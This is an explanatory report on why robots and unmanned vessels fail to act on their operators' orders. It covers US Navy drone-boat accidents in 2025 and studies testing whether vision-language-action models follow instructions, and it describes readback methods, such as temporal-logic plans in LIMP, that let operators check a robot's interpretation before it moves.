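The published explanations of the accident differ. *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, DefenseScoop's original report, quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command. Manson calls it a "fat-finger mistake". In August 2025, Reuters quoted an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software.

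These explanations may all be true. An operator can press the wrong key, and a system can also be badly designed if one wrong key can release a boat under tow. Releasing a lock is different from ordering a boat to move, so a full explanation has to include what happened between the two. L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company, and told Reuters that it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. BlackSea Technologies, which built the boat, declined to comment to Reuters.

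The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and began adding procedures. According to Manson, the boats also got a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies agreed to share safety lessons.

Both changes address a weakness of acknowledgements. The message that an order has arrived normally goes to the sender, but someone who sent the order by accident has no reason to look for a reply. In this case, the person in danger was also not the sender. A display on the boat can warn anyone nearby who is looking at it, and with the button, a message alone should no longer be enough to release the boat.

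### The boats that stopped, May 2025

About a month before the towing accident, drone boats in another Navy exercise had the opposite problem when they reportedly stopped responding to commands and became a hazard to other vessels. They were running Anduril Industries' Lattice software. This account comes from OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, a computer-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence for the technical details.

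The aftermath is better documented. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* article about the exercise. Military personnel spent the night towing boats to shore and finished at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to the OECD summaries, Anduril responded to the wider coverage of its failed tests by saying that failures are part of development.

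If the boats rejected commands that they could not validate and then idled, they may have behaved as their designers intended. Many machines are designed to stop when something is wrong. A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle usually causes only a delay, but a boat that stops at sea can drift and get in the way of other traffic. It is also hard to tell from the shore whether a silent boat has rejected a command, missed it or had a software crash, and each calls for a different response. Resending the command may help if the message was lost, but not if the boat is rejecting it.

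In another Navy test, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reports. The boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. Reuters does not report that the stalled boat had refused an order, so the incident shows only that stopping can be dangerous, not why the boat stopped. Reuters's unnamed source again blamed a mix of software failures and human error. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, according to two other people familiar with the matter.

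The May and June cases suggest opposite design changes. Stricter checks make a boat less likely to act on a mistake made at the dock, but more likely to reject an order it needs. Even the new button may have this drawback, because if someone has to press it on the boat itself, the crew must do so before leaving the boat alone at sea. How strict the checks should be depends on whether stopping or moving is more dangerous at the time, which can change between the harbour and open water.

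### Which evidence was missing

The accidents call for different checks, because the machine's ordinary status messages could have been accurate in every case.

| Fault | Case | Why ordinary status messages may not reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial load | Two Orlando drones missed the new centre, and the crew may not have sent the final paths at all. | An older file can be complete and valid. | A comparison of versions across the fleet |
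| Wrong content | The Orlando show had the wrong centre, heading and fence buffer. | The drones' data can match the laptop exactly. | A second person who compares the settings with the plan and the site |
| Unintended order | A message released the lock on a boat under tow. | The message is valid, and its sender isn't expecting a reply. | A separate, deliberate action before the machine can move |
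| Rejected order | Boats reportedly stopped responding in the May exercise. | Silence can also mean a lost message or a crash. | A stated reason for the refusal, and a safe way to wait |

The boundaries between these categories depend partly on what counts as the order. The fence setting in Orlando was wrong by the company's new standard, but the error was also a failed update of the laptop. If operators had checked only the drones against the laptop, all of them could have matched even though the laptop was out of date. An operator who compares versions therefore has to start with the approved plan and check every computer between it and the machine.

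### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators can explain a single event in detail, but their reports don't show how often orders go wrong, because nobody investigates the many orders that load without incident. The Orlando pilot's 300 or so shows are limited evidence that his usual methods were safe, even if the first 299 all ended without an accident. If every show carried the same independent 1 in 100 risk of an accident, which few cities would knowingly accept above a crowd, a clean run of that length would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05.

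An accident report alone also can't show which irregularities are dangerous. The 5-metre buffer was the company's own standard until twelve days before the Orlando show, so its crews had presumably flown earlier shows with the setting that investigators later listed as an error. It is just as hard to tell whether the rejection of launch data matters. If some drones reject data before 30% of all shows, an accident unrelated to rejections still has a 30% chance of following one. Finding out whether rejections matter would mean comparing accident rates for shows with and without them, which requires records of shows that had no accident.

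This evidence mostly leaves out checks that worked, because a pilot who notices a misplaced centre and corrects it causes no accident and usually leaves no public record. The Orlando findings are a good reason to have a second pilot verify the settings, but we can't tell from them what share of wrong settings a second pilot would catch. Companies could begin to measure that by recording every error they find before launch, along with the number of launches.

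## If a robot does the right thing, has it understood the instruction?

When a drone flies the path in its loaded script, the flight is good evidence that it had the right file. Correct behavior is much weaker evidence that a vision-language-action model (VLA) has understood an instruction, because the model keeps no readable record of its goal. Suppose an operator says "bring the red book to the sofa" and the robot does. It may have chosen that book because of the instruction. But if every demonstration at this table showed someone fetching the red book, the robot might have fetched it whatever the operator said. The operator would have to ask for a different book to tell which happened.

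### How the scene can stand in for the order

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

The first factor on the right is habit, or how likely each action is in this scene before anyone has spoken. The second is fit, or how likely this instruction would be if that action were the right one. The sign ∝ means the products still need scaling so that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. A VLA doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows that the instruction has to outweigh habit when the two favor different actions.

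Suppose that in training the robot fetched the red book 49 times for every time it fetched the blue one, and the operator now asks for the blue one. If the model has learned that this request fits the blue book 500 times better than the red, the odds are 500 to 49 for blue, and the robot fetches the blue book about 91% of the time. If it has learned only a fivefold difference, the odds are 49 to 5 for red, and the robot fetches the red book about 91% of the time. The request still shifts the odds, but too little to overcome the habit from training. If the operator asked for the red book instead, with the same fivefold difference in favour of red, the robot would fetch it more than 99% of the time.

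Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn a strong fit. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so that a cabinet in view almost always goes with "open the cabinet". They express the consequence as a limit:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is for someone who can see the scene. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the model can learn nothing from the words that it couldn't learn from the picture. If four instructions are equally common in a scene, the words can contribute up to two bits. The volume of image data may add to the imbalance. Fang and colleagues note that an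 instruction typically takes up a few dozen tokens and the images hundreds or thousands.

### Taking the words away

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and success rates above 90% are common. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. They replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a random string of letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the dressing, it grasped at the empty spot. They illustrate these failures with individual scenes and give no success rate for the nonsense instructions, so the paper doesn't show how often the failures occur.

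Fang and colleagues ran three vision-language-action models on the LIBERO benchmark with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%. The rate for π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and for the older π0 from 94.2% to 18.5%.

π0's steep fall might suggest that it was the best listener of the three. That doesn't follow, because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and unfamiliar input can upset a model for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. Removing the words is a one-sided test. A robot that succeeds without them didn't need them, but one that fails without them may still be unable to follow a different order.

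Lian and colleagues went further and trained a model without instructions from the start, which tests the benchmark more than the model. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the vision-only model succeeded in 44.6% of trials and an otherwise similar model with instructions in 47.8%. On LIBERO the gap depended on the group of tasks:

| LIBERO group | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
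|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene belongs to one task, so a model can identify the task from the scene alone. In the Goal group, several tasks use the same bowls, stove and drawer. A high score there shows that the model uses the words to select the task, but not that it could follow an order outside the trained set, since it may treat the sentence as little more than a label for one of a few memorised routines.

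Developers can't rely on the training error to reveal the fault either. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the vision-only model reached an error of 0.13, fairly close to the 0.08 for the model with instructions. But the vision-only model almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

A counterfactual instruction is a different but feasible instruction in the same scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of these instructions, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks set in LIBERO's scenes. Some tasks involve an object that was only in the background during training, and others involve an object that was not included when the model was trained on these tasks. For each run, the researchers recorded whether the robot did the new task and whether it did the old one.

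| Model | Old task, usual instruction | Old task, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 shows why the empty instruction wasn't enough. It rarely completed the old task when it had no words, yet it completed the old task in 45% of runs when the words asked for something else.

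Low success on the new tasks could also mean that the models lacked the skill. The last column is stronger evidence, because a robot that completes the wrong task has shown skill. Fang and colleagues also separated the two explanations by removing the object that the robot had learned to pick up, in one group of tasks, and leaving the new instruction unchanged. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20% to 40%. Removing an object doesn't teach a robot anything, so the object must have been drawing the arm towards it. The other 60% of runs failed, perhaps because the models couldn't do those tasks well.

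They found the same pattern on a real arm. They trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups, then tested each instruction ten times. When told to take the middle cup, the robot went for it every time and succeeded nine times. But it also went for the middle cup in eight of the ten trials for the left cup and seven of the ten for the right. An operator who tested only the middle-cup instruction would not have seen this problem.

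Robots can fail in a similar way when an order is shortened. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", the robot often moved both fruits when the order mentioned only the apple. If only half of a familiar order loaded, the robot might still complete the whole task from memory, and the operator might not notice that the other half was missing.

The test also works in reverse, with the words fixed and the picture changed. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a small VLA on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then tested it on 100 cases. The arm moved in the commanded direction in 98% of cases with the usual image, 63% with no image, and 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in only 35%. Random guessing would average 50% and would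 score 35% or lower less than once in 500 such tests, so confusion alone doesn't explain the last result, and the image must have influenced the arm to move against the command.

### Two orders at the same junction

The problem is harder to notice in a driverless car, because the car can drive well while going somewhere other than where it was told. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action (VLA) driving models with pairs of opposed orders. For example, at a junction where turning left and going straight are both safe and legal, the car is told to turn left in one run and to go straight in the other, with the same starting scene and settings. A car that always turns left follows half of the orders but never both orders in a pair.

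One test in the CARLA driving simulator used 64 pairs of orders, with each order given in three wordings, for a total of 384 runs per system. Across six systems, 93.2% of the successful runs were ones where the system failed the other order in the pair. LMDrive had the highest success rate on individual orders, 12.2%, but never completed both orders in a pair. No system completed both orders of a pair in all three wordings.

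The 93.2% is less damning than it sounds, because most of it may reflect systems that seldom completed any of these orders, whatever part language played. If a car completed each order 8% of the time, independently of how it did on the paired order, it would fail the paired order in 92% of the cases where it succeeded on the first.

Another measurement in the same study tests understanding more directly. Using recordings of real driving, You and colleagues compared the paths that four systems predicted for the two orders in each pair. Changing the order barely changed the predicted path. Over 441 pairs, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, while each system's two predictions were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart.

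A car could score well on ordinary driving measures without acting on its passenger's requests. In 60 runs through reconstructed real streets, a system called Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it completed none of the 30 pairs.

### Instructions about how to do the task

Operators also tell a robot how to do a task, especially after a failure, with advice such as "grasp the carrot by its green end" or "go a bit further left". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice helps. The researchers ran VLAs on four pick-and-place tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator and gave the video of each failure to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model, which wrote a correction of one or two sentences. They checked 50 of these corrections themselves and judged that 44 gave the real cause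 of the failure.

They restarted each failed run from the same position in three ways. The first, a plain retry, kept the original instruction and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The second added the correction. The third added a reversed correction, in which, for example, "further to the right" became "further to the left".

This design separates effects that a simple before-and-after test would mix up. A robot may succeed after advice just because it had another try, and the plain retry shows how often that is enough. The reversed correction has much the same length, style and vocabulary as the real one, so any difference in results between them must come from the advice's meaning. If a model used the advice, it should succeed most often after real corrections and least often after reversed ones.

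Three general-purpose models failed 390 runs in total. The plain retry fixed 28.2% of these failures, the correction 12.8% and the reversed correction 11.8%. The correction, which gave good advice, fixed four more runs than the reversed correction, which gave the opposite advice. Two other models, which their developers had designed to follow instructions better, also did best with the plain retry.

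One weakness of the comparison is that the corrections kept the old random seed, which had already led to a failure. Park and colleagues therefore repeated them with the retry's new seed. Over all five models, the retry rescued 20.9% of failures, the correction 10.8% and the reversed correction 10.5%, so the seed didn't explain the corrections' lower rate. The presence of an extra sentence didn't explain it either, because with the old seed, a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction rescued 19.7%, against 10.2% for the corrections.

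The advice roughly halved the robots' chance of recovering, but it didn't steer them. In runs where the correction and its reversal named opposite directions, the arm moved in the direction it was given 53.5% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance. An operator of one of these models would have done better to restart the task than to explain what went wrong.

### A test an operator can run

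These experiments suggest that operators can check understanding by changing the order while keeping the scene the same, then seeing whether the behaviour changes as the new order requires. The robot can't tell from an unchanged scene which order it has received. The change in behaviour has to match the new order, because the corrections altered what the arms did without guiding them.

In this example, a red book and a blue book sit on a table, and the robot has mostly fetched the red one. The operator gives four orders, one of them empty, and puts both books back in the same places after each run. The accompanying table compares three imaginary robots.

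| Order | Always fetches the red book | Fetches red if the order contains "red", otherwise blue | Follows the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the red book." | Red | Red | Red |
| "Bring the blue book." | Red | Blue | Blue |
| "Bring the book that isn't red." | Red | Red | Blue |
| (empty) | Red | Blue | Waits or asks |

All three robots pass on the usual order, which is probably also the one used in the sales demonstration. The robot that runs on habit fails when asked for the blue book, and the one that reacts to a single word fails when asked for "the book that isn't red." An empty order has no correct book, so the robot's response shows its default. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, its grasps still clustered around the object from training. A robot that moves on an empty order may still follow real ones, because its training may never have included an example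 of waiting, but the operator now knows what it will tend to do if an order fails to arrive.

One run of each order is too few to rule out luck. A robot that picked a book at random would get both the red and the blue order right a quarter of the time. With five runs of each, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Smaller faults take more runs to find. A robot that takes the wrong book one time in four still has a 6% chance of getting all ten right (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

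It helps to record which book the arm goes for separately from whether the book reaches the sofa. A robot that picks the blue book and drops it has a problem with its grip, which the operator can fix without worrying about language. If the robot keeps going for the red book, the operator can remove it and repeat the order for the blue one. Success would then suggest that habit was the problem, and reaching for the empty spot would suggest it even more strongly. Other failures may mean that the robot can't recognise or lift the blue book.

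The orders also need to be clear to a person, or the test will measure the ambiguity of the sentence. A pass covers only the kind of difference the operator tested. A robot that tells red from blue may still ignore "go round the rug", so any constraint that matters for safety needs its own pair of orders. This is too much work to repeat before every task, so it makes more sense to do it when the robot arrives and whenever the supplier updates the model.

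### Giving the words more influence

One remedy works on a model that is already in use. Fang and colleagues call it counterfactual action guidance. The system calculates one movement with the instruction and another from the image alone, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω (a_instruction − a_image)

Here a_instruction is the movement with the words, a_image is the movement without them, and ω sets how strongly the difference counts. With ω = 1 the result is the model's ordinary output. Suppose the image alone would send the arm 10 centimetres to the right, towards the usual cup, and an order for the left cup reduces that to 2 centimetres to the right. The words have shifted the movement 8 centimetres to the left, but the arm still goes right. With ω = 1.5 the movement becomes 10 + 1.5 × (2 − 10) = −2, or 2 centimetres to the left. With ω = 3 it becomes 14 centimetres to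 the left, which may well overshoot. The researchers found that too large a value made the arm less accurate. If the words make no difference to the movement, changing ω can't help.

On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% when the same model supplied both movements, and to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied a_image. With that separate model, the robot did the old task in 36.2% of runs instead of 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, which had depended most on the image, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. On the real arm, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points. Yet the guided robot went for the left cup in only three of ten trials when told to, and for the right cup in four, so it would still fail the operator's test. Guidance also increased the time for each calculation from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the version with a separate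 model roughly doubled memory use.

Other remedies change the training. *LangForce* trains a model on two versions of each example. In one, the part that controls the arm has access only to the image, and in the other it also has the instruction. The method then rewards the model when its plan for the arm carries information about the instruction that the image alone couldn't supply. Lian and colleagues report that the success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. But when Park and colleagues tested this model, among others, it hadn't learned to use corrections about movement, which rescued 5 of its 84 failures, against 8 for a plain retry.

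Lin and colleagues first trained a model to move without images, then trained it on ordinary tasks with them. For the first stage, they cut 9,560 recorded demonstrations into short pieces, kept the 33,116 that passed a human check, and labelled each with a plain description of the movement. The model learned from these labels and the arm's own position. They then tested it on a real arm that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or set a drink in one of nine squares. Only the instruction identified the target. Average success was 38.3% without the first stage and 81.7% with it. Training on the same short pieces with the images left in gave 48.3%, so the gain didn't come merely from having more examples. These are the most encouraging real-robot results among the remedies, although each task had only 20 trials per model and the model had trained on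 demonstrations of the same three tasks.

Training a robot on more detailed instruction labels can make it follow corrections more often without reliably making it better at completing tasks. A typical robot recording has one sentence for the whole task, even if the task involves many movements. Park and colleagues added about 273,000 sentences that described each stage, such as moving down over a spoon until the gripper lines up with it. After this training, the arm moved in the direction named in a correction in 84% of runs, compared with 53% for models that had the same amount of training on the original labels. But when the retrained models failed a task, giving a correction led to success in 12.1% of cases, compared with 14.4% for retrying without one.

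They also built tasks in which success depends on the advice. In one, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the robot can learn which side is open only from the instruction. In every run that got the carrot onto the plate, the gripper had passed over the barrier. When the instruction named an end of the carrot to hold, the retrained models chose that end in 35% of their successful runs, compared with about 50% expected if they had ignored the instruction. The new labels had mostly described directions of movement and seldom mentioned parts of objects, so the models had apparently learned to follow little beyond the kind of advice they had practised.

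More varied demonstrations may be the simplest remedy. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, π0.5 never put a cup in a basket when its training included no demonstrations of that task. It succeeded in two trials out of ten after one demonstration and in eight after two. The added demonstrations helped less with the left cup, where successes rose from none to one to four. Lian and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately collect scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that a model has to rely on the instruction.

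### How far the results reach

All six studies used models that the researchers could download or train themselves. Most trials took place in simulators, and several studies share the same few sets of tasks, so a quirk of LIBERO or SimplerEnv could affect more than one study. The findings don't show how a closed commercial robot model would behave. Its maker may have trained it on far more varied orders, or may have adapted it to a customer's site with a handful of repeated tasks, the situation that produced these failures.

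That last adjustment, known as fine-tuning, matters a good deal. Most of the robot-arm models had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, and in the cup experiment the researchers deliberately made the training lopsided. Some ability from the earlier, broader training remains after fine-tuning. After being fine-tuned on picking up a cup, π0.5 still picked up a Rubik's Cube in five trials out of ten and a basketball in six, though neither object had appeared in the fine-tuning. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot went back to the task it had practised.

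A buyer can therefore learn little from a supplier's success rate on standard tasks. The buyer would learn more by asking for results on pairs of opposed orders in the same scene, from the version of the model that will be deployed, and then repeating a few of those pairs on site.

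## How can a robot show its interpretation before it moves?

Pairs of opposed orders can show whether a robot generally responds to orders, but an operator also needs to know how it has interpreted a particular new order. The usual method is a readback, in which the receiver restates the order and the sender compares it with what they meant, as pilots and air traffic controllers do. A robot can restate an order in words, as a formula, on a map or as a picture of its planned movement. Suppose the order is "take the red book on the table to the sofa, and keep off the rug".

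| Readback | What the operator gets | Misreadings it can reveal | Misreadings it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same sentence | A misheard or missing word | Any mistake made after the words arrived |
| Paraphrase | "I'll carry the red book to the sofa without crossing the rug." | A wrong action or a dropped condition | The wrong red book |
| Chosen objects | Outlines round one book, one sofa and one rug in the camera picture | The wrong object | The wrong order of steps, or a rule that ends too early |
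| Formal task description | A formula and a list of what its symbols mean | A missing step or constraint | A symbol attached to the wrong object |
| Simulated plan | An animation of the robot doing the task | An unwanted route or sequence | Anything missing from the robot's map |
| Path in the room | A line drawn over the real floor, seen through a headset | A route through something the map lacks | A missing rule that this route happens to obey |

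The readbacks further down the table generally expose more, but a picture of the plan can't replace the formula. An animation shows only one way of doing the task, so if the robot has lost the rule about the rug but its shortest route happens to miss the rug, the animation will still look correct. The formula covers every route the robot might take, including the one it chooses after somebody blocks the first.

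### "Go to A, then B, and never enter C"

A hospital robot shows how much a good paraphrase can hide. Let A be a cleaning station, B a ward and C an isolation room. In temporal logic, time is a series of steps, and the letter A is true at each step when the robot is at A. A program might translate the order as

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C

F means "now or at some later step", G means "now and at every later step", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So F B is true if the robot is at the ward now or later. F (A ∧ F B) is true if the robot is at the cleaning station now or later, and is at the ward at that step or a later one. G ¬C is true if the robot is outside the isolation room now and at every later step.

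Nothing in the formula restricts where the robot goes before it reaches A. If the ward lies between the robot and the cleaning station, the shortest route may run through the ward, on to the station and back to the ward. That route satisfies the formula, even though the robot has driven through the ward before anyone cleaned it. Another condition forbids this:

¬B U A

U means "until". The part on its left must hold at every step before the part on its right becomes true, and the right part must eventually become true. The robot must therefore stay out of the ward until it reaches the cleaning station.

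| Places visited, in order | F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C | The same, with ¬B U A added |
|---|---|---|
| Station, ward | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ward, station, ward | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ward, station | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Station, isolation room, ward | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A robot with either formula could truthfully reply, "I will go to the cleaning station, then to the ward, and I will never enter the isolation room." To expose the difference, it would have to add something like "I may pass through the ward on the way to the cleaning station."

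Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, call the looser of these readings a sequenced visit and the tighter one an ordered visit. They also define a strict ordered visit, in which the robot must not return to A before it has been to B. The English word "then" can mean any of the three.

"Never" is ambiguous too. G ¬C covers the whole future, so, as Quartey points out, no finite stretch of good behaviour can prove that a robot has satisfied it. For a task that ends, an engineer can instead write (¬C) U (g ∧ ¬C), where g means that the robot has reached its goal. The English readback would be the same, but this ban lapses once the robot arrives, so the robot could drive into the isolation room an hour later.

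### LIMP: from a sentence to a map

LIMP (Language Instruction grounding for Motion Planning) gives the most detailed readback of these systems. Quartey and three co-authors introduced it in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), and the Brown dissertation describes it more fully. The robot starts with a three-dimensional map of the building and the photographs it took while making the map. The map has no labels showing where things are.

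In one example, an operator tells the robot to take a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it, and to be careful of another robot that is also in front of the toy. A language model, GPT-4, first drafts a formula whose symbols are just objects. It then rewrites the draft in terms of three skills, which are going near something, picking it up and releasing it:

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

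- A: the robot is near the green plush toy.
- B: it has picked up the toy.
- C: it is near the whiteboard in front of the toy.
- D: it is near the other robot.
- E: it has released the toy at the whiteboard.

Read strictly, this formula has the same kind of gap as the hospital one. It requires the robot to be clear of the other robot when it reaches the whiteboard, but not on the way there. The planner treats areas to avoid as obstacles, so in practice the robot may stay clear on the way too.

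Next, LIMP matches the symbols to locations on the map. One vision model searches the stored photographs for anything that matches "whiteboard" or "green plush toy", and another outlines each match. LIMP uses the depth readings to place the outlines on the map, then discards the wrong candidates with simple geometric tests. For example, a whiteboard counts as "in front of" the toy if its x-coordinate is smaller than the toy's by more than a set amount.

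That test depends on the map's axes, not on where the operator is standing. An operator who faces the other way could approve "the whiteboard in front of the toy" while thinking of a different whiteboard. The test can also leave two whiteboards, because it keeps every one that is in front of at least one green toy. LIMP's three-dimensional views show the operator which objects it selected, which would reveal either problem. However, the operator can't correct a wrong detection through the dialogue, and Quartey names such detections as the main source of error in this part of the system.

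LIMP has a dialogue for correcting its interpretation of the language in an instruction. It lists the objects it extracted from the instruction and asks whether they match the operator's intention. Then it lists the subgoals in order and asks again. If the operator answers no and explains the mistake, LIMP passes the explanation to GPT-4, which writes a new formula.

The subgoals come from a finite-state automaton, a chart of a task's stages and the conditions for moving from one to the next. A program derives this chart from the formula, and fixed rules turn its conditions into English, such as being near the toy and not yet having picked it up. The operator doesn't have to read logic, and the translation doesn't use a language model, which could obscure details.

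Even so, this dialogue would probably not reveal the problem with the ward. Apart from the isolation room, both hospital formulas would produce the same two subgoals in the published format: be at the cleaning station and not at the ward, then be at the ward. The formulas differ in what the robot may do before it completes the first subgoal, but the dialogue lists only the conditions that complete each one. An operator might even read "not at the ward" as a promise that the robot will stay out of the ward on the way. A map of the first leg would show whether the robot may enter the ward, by marking it as open or blocked.

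After the operator approves the interpretation, the planner chooses a path through the chart from start to finish. When the next stage needs a grasp or a release, the planner calls that skill. When the stage needs movement, the planner marks the goal and the forbidden areas on the map and searches for a route between them. If it finds no route, it goes back and tries another path through the chart.

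### How often the first translation was right

Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model lists the steps, and Code as Policies, in which the model writes a short program. Both used the same GPT-4 model and LIMP's methods for finding objects and routes, so the comparison mostly concerns how each system represents the task. A plan counted as successful if it met every constraint on place and time in the instruction.

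| Instructions | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 with detailed object descriptions | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| 25 with complex language | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| 25 with simple wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 37 with complex ordering | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| 39 with ordering and spatial descriptions | 79% | 38% | 38% |

These percentages work out to 118 successful plans out of 150 for LIMP, 95 for NLMap-SayCan and 82 for Code as Policies. Most of LIMP's advantage over each of the others came from instructions with complicated ordering, such as going past an elevator to a front desk and not returning to the elevator afterwards. LIMP was also better at identifying what to avoid. Its lists of things to avoid had an average word error rate of 0.04, against 0.12 and 0.24 for the other two, according to the original paper.

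LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan when the robot had to infer part of the instruction. For example, one speaker said they liked fruit and asked for something they would like on the yellow sofa. NLMap-SayCan was better at proposing a particular fruit. LIMP's translation method wasn't designed for such guesses, and a formula can't supply a choice the speaker never stated.

In 20 of the 150 cases, LIMP's sequence of subgoals did not match what the instructor intended. The dialogue is meant to catch such errors, but the main evaluation measured the translations before anyone had corrected them. In a separate test, plans succeeded more often after a few rounds of correction. Neither test measured how many of these errors ordinary users would notice, which depends on how well they understand such descriptions. The researchers also ran each instruction three times and scored the most common answer,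 so an operator who gets only one translation might get slightly worse results.

### Asking people which of their steps matter

LIMP relies on the wording of an order to determine what the speaker wants. People often include steps and sequences that they don't care about, and a robot that reads these back accurately will only confirm the unnecessary details. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) tried to find out what people intended by questioning them about their own instructions.

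Their web tool has five stages. A user describes a task for a hospital robot in ordinary language, then builds it as a list of actions. A program removes any action that the robot could infer from a later one, such as fetching the ibuprofen before delivering it, and the user can restore removed actions. For each remaining action, the user indicates whether the robot must do exactly that or only achieve the result. Finally, the user groups the actions whose order doesn't matter.

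Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online. They told 30 of them that the robot had to make sure a patient had ibuprofen and a doctor had an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own task. The two groups took part in separate studies, so differences between them may have causes other than the task. A planner calculated the steps a robot would take, and neither study used a physical robot.

Removing redundant actions cut the average list from 9.5 actions to 4.5 for the set task, counting only people whose lists achieved both goals, and from 5.9 to 3.1 for the open task. The shorter instructions also led to shorter plans when the researchers moved the items around the simulated hospital. For the set task, plans averaged 25.1 steps with the original lists and 17.8 with the shortened lists after users had also said where only the result mattered.

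Users sometimes wanted to keep actions that the program had removed as redundant. In the open task, 40% of users restored at least one. One participant in the set task saw the extra steps as part of the order, explaining that the procedure mattered more to them than the end result.

The results on words that imply order apply to the A and B example. The set task had no required sequence, yet 77% of participants used words such as "then" or "after" to describe it. In the open task, 22 of the 30 participants with usable data included a word that suggested a sequence or a grouping, but only 13 went on to group their steps in a way that matched any of those words. A robot will therefore sometimes be wrong whether it treats every "then" as a strict requirement or ignores the word.

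Distill did little to help people who had specified the wrong task. Of 28 usable responses to the set task, 21 achieved both goals after the program removed redundant actions, 5 achieved one and 2 achieved neither. These numbers didn't change after users reviewed the result. The questions helped people trim and loosen what they had written, but didn't prompt anyone to notice the missing X-ray file. A readback of the expected outcome, such as "at the end, the patient will have ibuprofen and the doctor will have nothing new", might have done so.

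### A robot that says what it will change

When a robot is touching someone, there isn't time to go through a list of subgoals. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a robot that helps with personal care and talks about its movements. Lindahl (2026) reports in the university's account of the project that an early version only announced each planned motion before making it, and that this helped people anticipate contact. The later version also takes spoken requests and replies to them.

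In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 18 people aged 74 to 90 at a retirement community. The robot scratched participants' arms, fed them applesauce and wiped their forearms with a cloth. Participants could ask it to change the position of the scratching, the speed of the feeding and the pressure of the wiping.

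When someone spoke, the arm paused while a language model worked out the change, then resumed after 1.7 seconds on average. When a person said "go faster please", for instance, the robot replied "I'm moving twice as fast." If a request was unclear, the robot left the motion unchanged and asked what the person wanted, which happened after 17% of utterances. If the request was clear, the robot acted on it without waiting for approval, so the spoken reply gave the person a chance to object but didn't require them to confirm.

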